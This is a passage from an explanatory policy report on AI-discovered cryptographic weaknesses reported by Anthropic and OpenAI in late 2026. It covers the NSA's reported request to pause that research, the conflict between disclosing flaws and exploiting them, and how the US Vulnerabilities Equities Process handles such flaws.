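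The order does little about this shortage. Section 2(e) directs budget officials to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, but doesn't mention money for repairs. CSIS recommends that Congress fund both, with help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Repairs seem a better use of additional money, because more reports would only add to the backlog.

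Even a very effective clearinghouse would probably have stopped few of the attacks the NCSC described, because patching a product doesn't replace a password that a company left exposed or close a connection it forgot about. The FBI similarly found that AI-run attacks combine several minor mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. It advised defenders to fix whatever lies on the path to their most important systems, instead of following a general list ordered by severity. Gold Eagle can't tailor its national ranking of flaws to every hospital, because it can't know how each one's network is laid out.

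### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. If a mathematician finds a shortcut, every product that relies on the problem becomes weaker. A patch can't remove the shortcut, so users have to switch to a different method, which can take a large organisation years.

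In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. They disclosed this on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. The weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses.

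They had gone to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The events became public in pieces, partly through unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold, according to Reuters' sources |
| November | Google largely stops its own, according to the same sources |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused too |
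| 2 December | US agencies announce that American companies have disclosed discoveries about cryptography in current use |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for a pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering further restrictions |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology |

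The government sent a confusing message on 2 December. The NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. One possible explanation is that the NSA worries about secrets that must be kept for decades. A foreign agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a practical attack, even if that takes years.

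Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods now in use, The Record reported that month. The NCSC also saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation makes it much less likely that the companies were exaggerating. But Britain is a close US ally, the NCSC had received its information from the US government, and academic cryptographers have had nothing to check.

Withholding the details keeps them from criminals but also leaves ordinary users unable to tell whether they are affected. The Rupture Brief points out that the statement does not cover whether the weaknesses extend to elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. A bank that uses several older methods can't tell which to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought their own switch to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

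### The reported pause

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times account and notes that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. The joint statement two days later did not announce a pause.

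Two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, and limits on commercial customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The NSA would also get a first look at significant findings. It had already shown these proposals to the companies.

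On 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", in a statement quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It said foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against these services while advancing research that improves national security. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, presents the statement as a response to the reports of a pause.

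The passages Lotz quotes contain no denial that the NSA asked for a halt. An agency could ask three companies to stop work on one subject and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology in general. The quoted passages also don't explain what the collaboration involves, such as whether the NSA gives companies classified warnings about particular spies. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that kind of sharing, which would give developers information they can't get elsewhere. On 9 December Cimpanu was still listing Anthropic's halt to encryption research among the week's news.

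The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued against slowing such research in an article that the companies cited, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign team finds a weakness while American researchers are idle, defenders lose the warning that American research could have given them.

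A pause means fewer people learn the secrets and can leak them, and it gives users time to change their systems. But it works only if users switch before rivals find the weaknesses. CSIS reports that most assessments put China less than a year behind the American companies in models with advanced hacking skills, if it is behind at all. Many organisations will need longer than that to replace their encryption.

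Goldwasser's argument is strongest for research on the new standards. People trust a method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and a general pause would stop some of the best available tests just as users are moving to those standards. The argument is weaker for further attacks on the older methods, which users already have good reason to abandon.

### When the agency that receives a flaw could also use it

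The NSA protects American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. A weakness in common encryption helps it break in as long as other countries don't know about the weakness. If companies showed the NSA their findings first, the agency could use a weakness against foreign targets while everyone else, including American hospitals and banks, remained exposed to anyone who discovered it independently.

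The NSA's record gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which it could have kept secret and used for spying. But in 2014 NIST dropped a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. In this case the NSA publicly urged people to stop using the older methods, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to exploit them. It could still benefit from foreign targets that are slow to switch.

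The United States has a procedure for such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to a secretariat that the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a review board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. Its members include the Treasury, the Commerce Department and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the NSA. An agency that loses can take the matter to the National Security Council.
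4. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the product's maker within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

The process gives agencies that want flaws fixed a real say in the decision, but it suits the cryptography findings poorly. It assumes that a flawed product has a maker who can repair it, but a mathematical weakness affects thousands of products at once. It also governs what agencies do with a flaw, so it doesn't stop a private company from publishing its own discovery. Under the charter, agreements with private partners can limit the government's freedom to disclose flaws. A confidentiality clause meant to protect a developer's secrets could therefore also help keep a dangerous flaw secret.

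Britain and Australia have the same conflict. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, and Crowe's centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate. According to GovCIO Media & Research, Crowe said Australia had worked on legislation to ensure that agencies use what companies share only for security purposes. Such a limit would be most useful if it clearly ruled out spying.

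The 2015 sharing law sets a comparable limit. Federal agencies may use the indicators they receive under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems and investigating certain crimes. The list doesn't include breaking into a foreign network to gather intelligence. A weakness in widely used encryption probably counts as a security vulnerability under the law, so the limit could apply to what Anthropic and OpenAI found. But the companies didn't say in their statement whether they reported their findings under that law.
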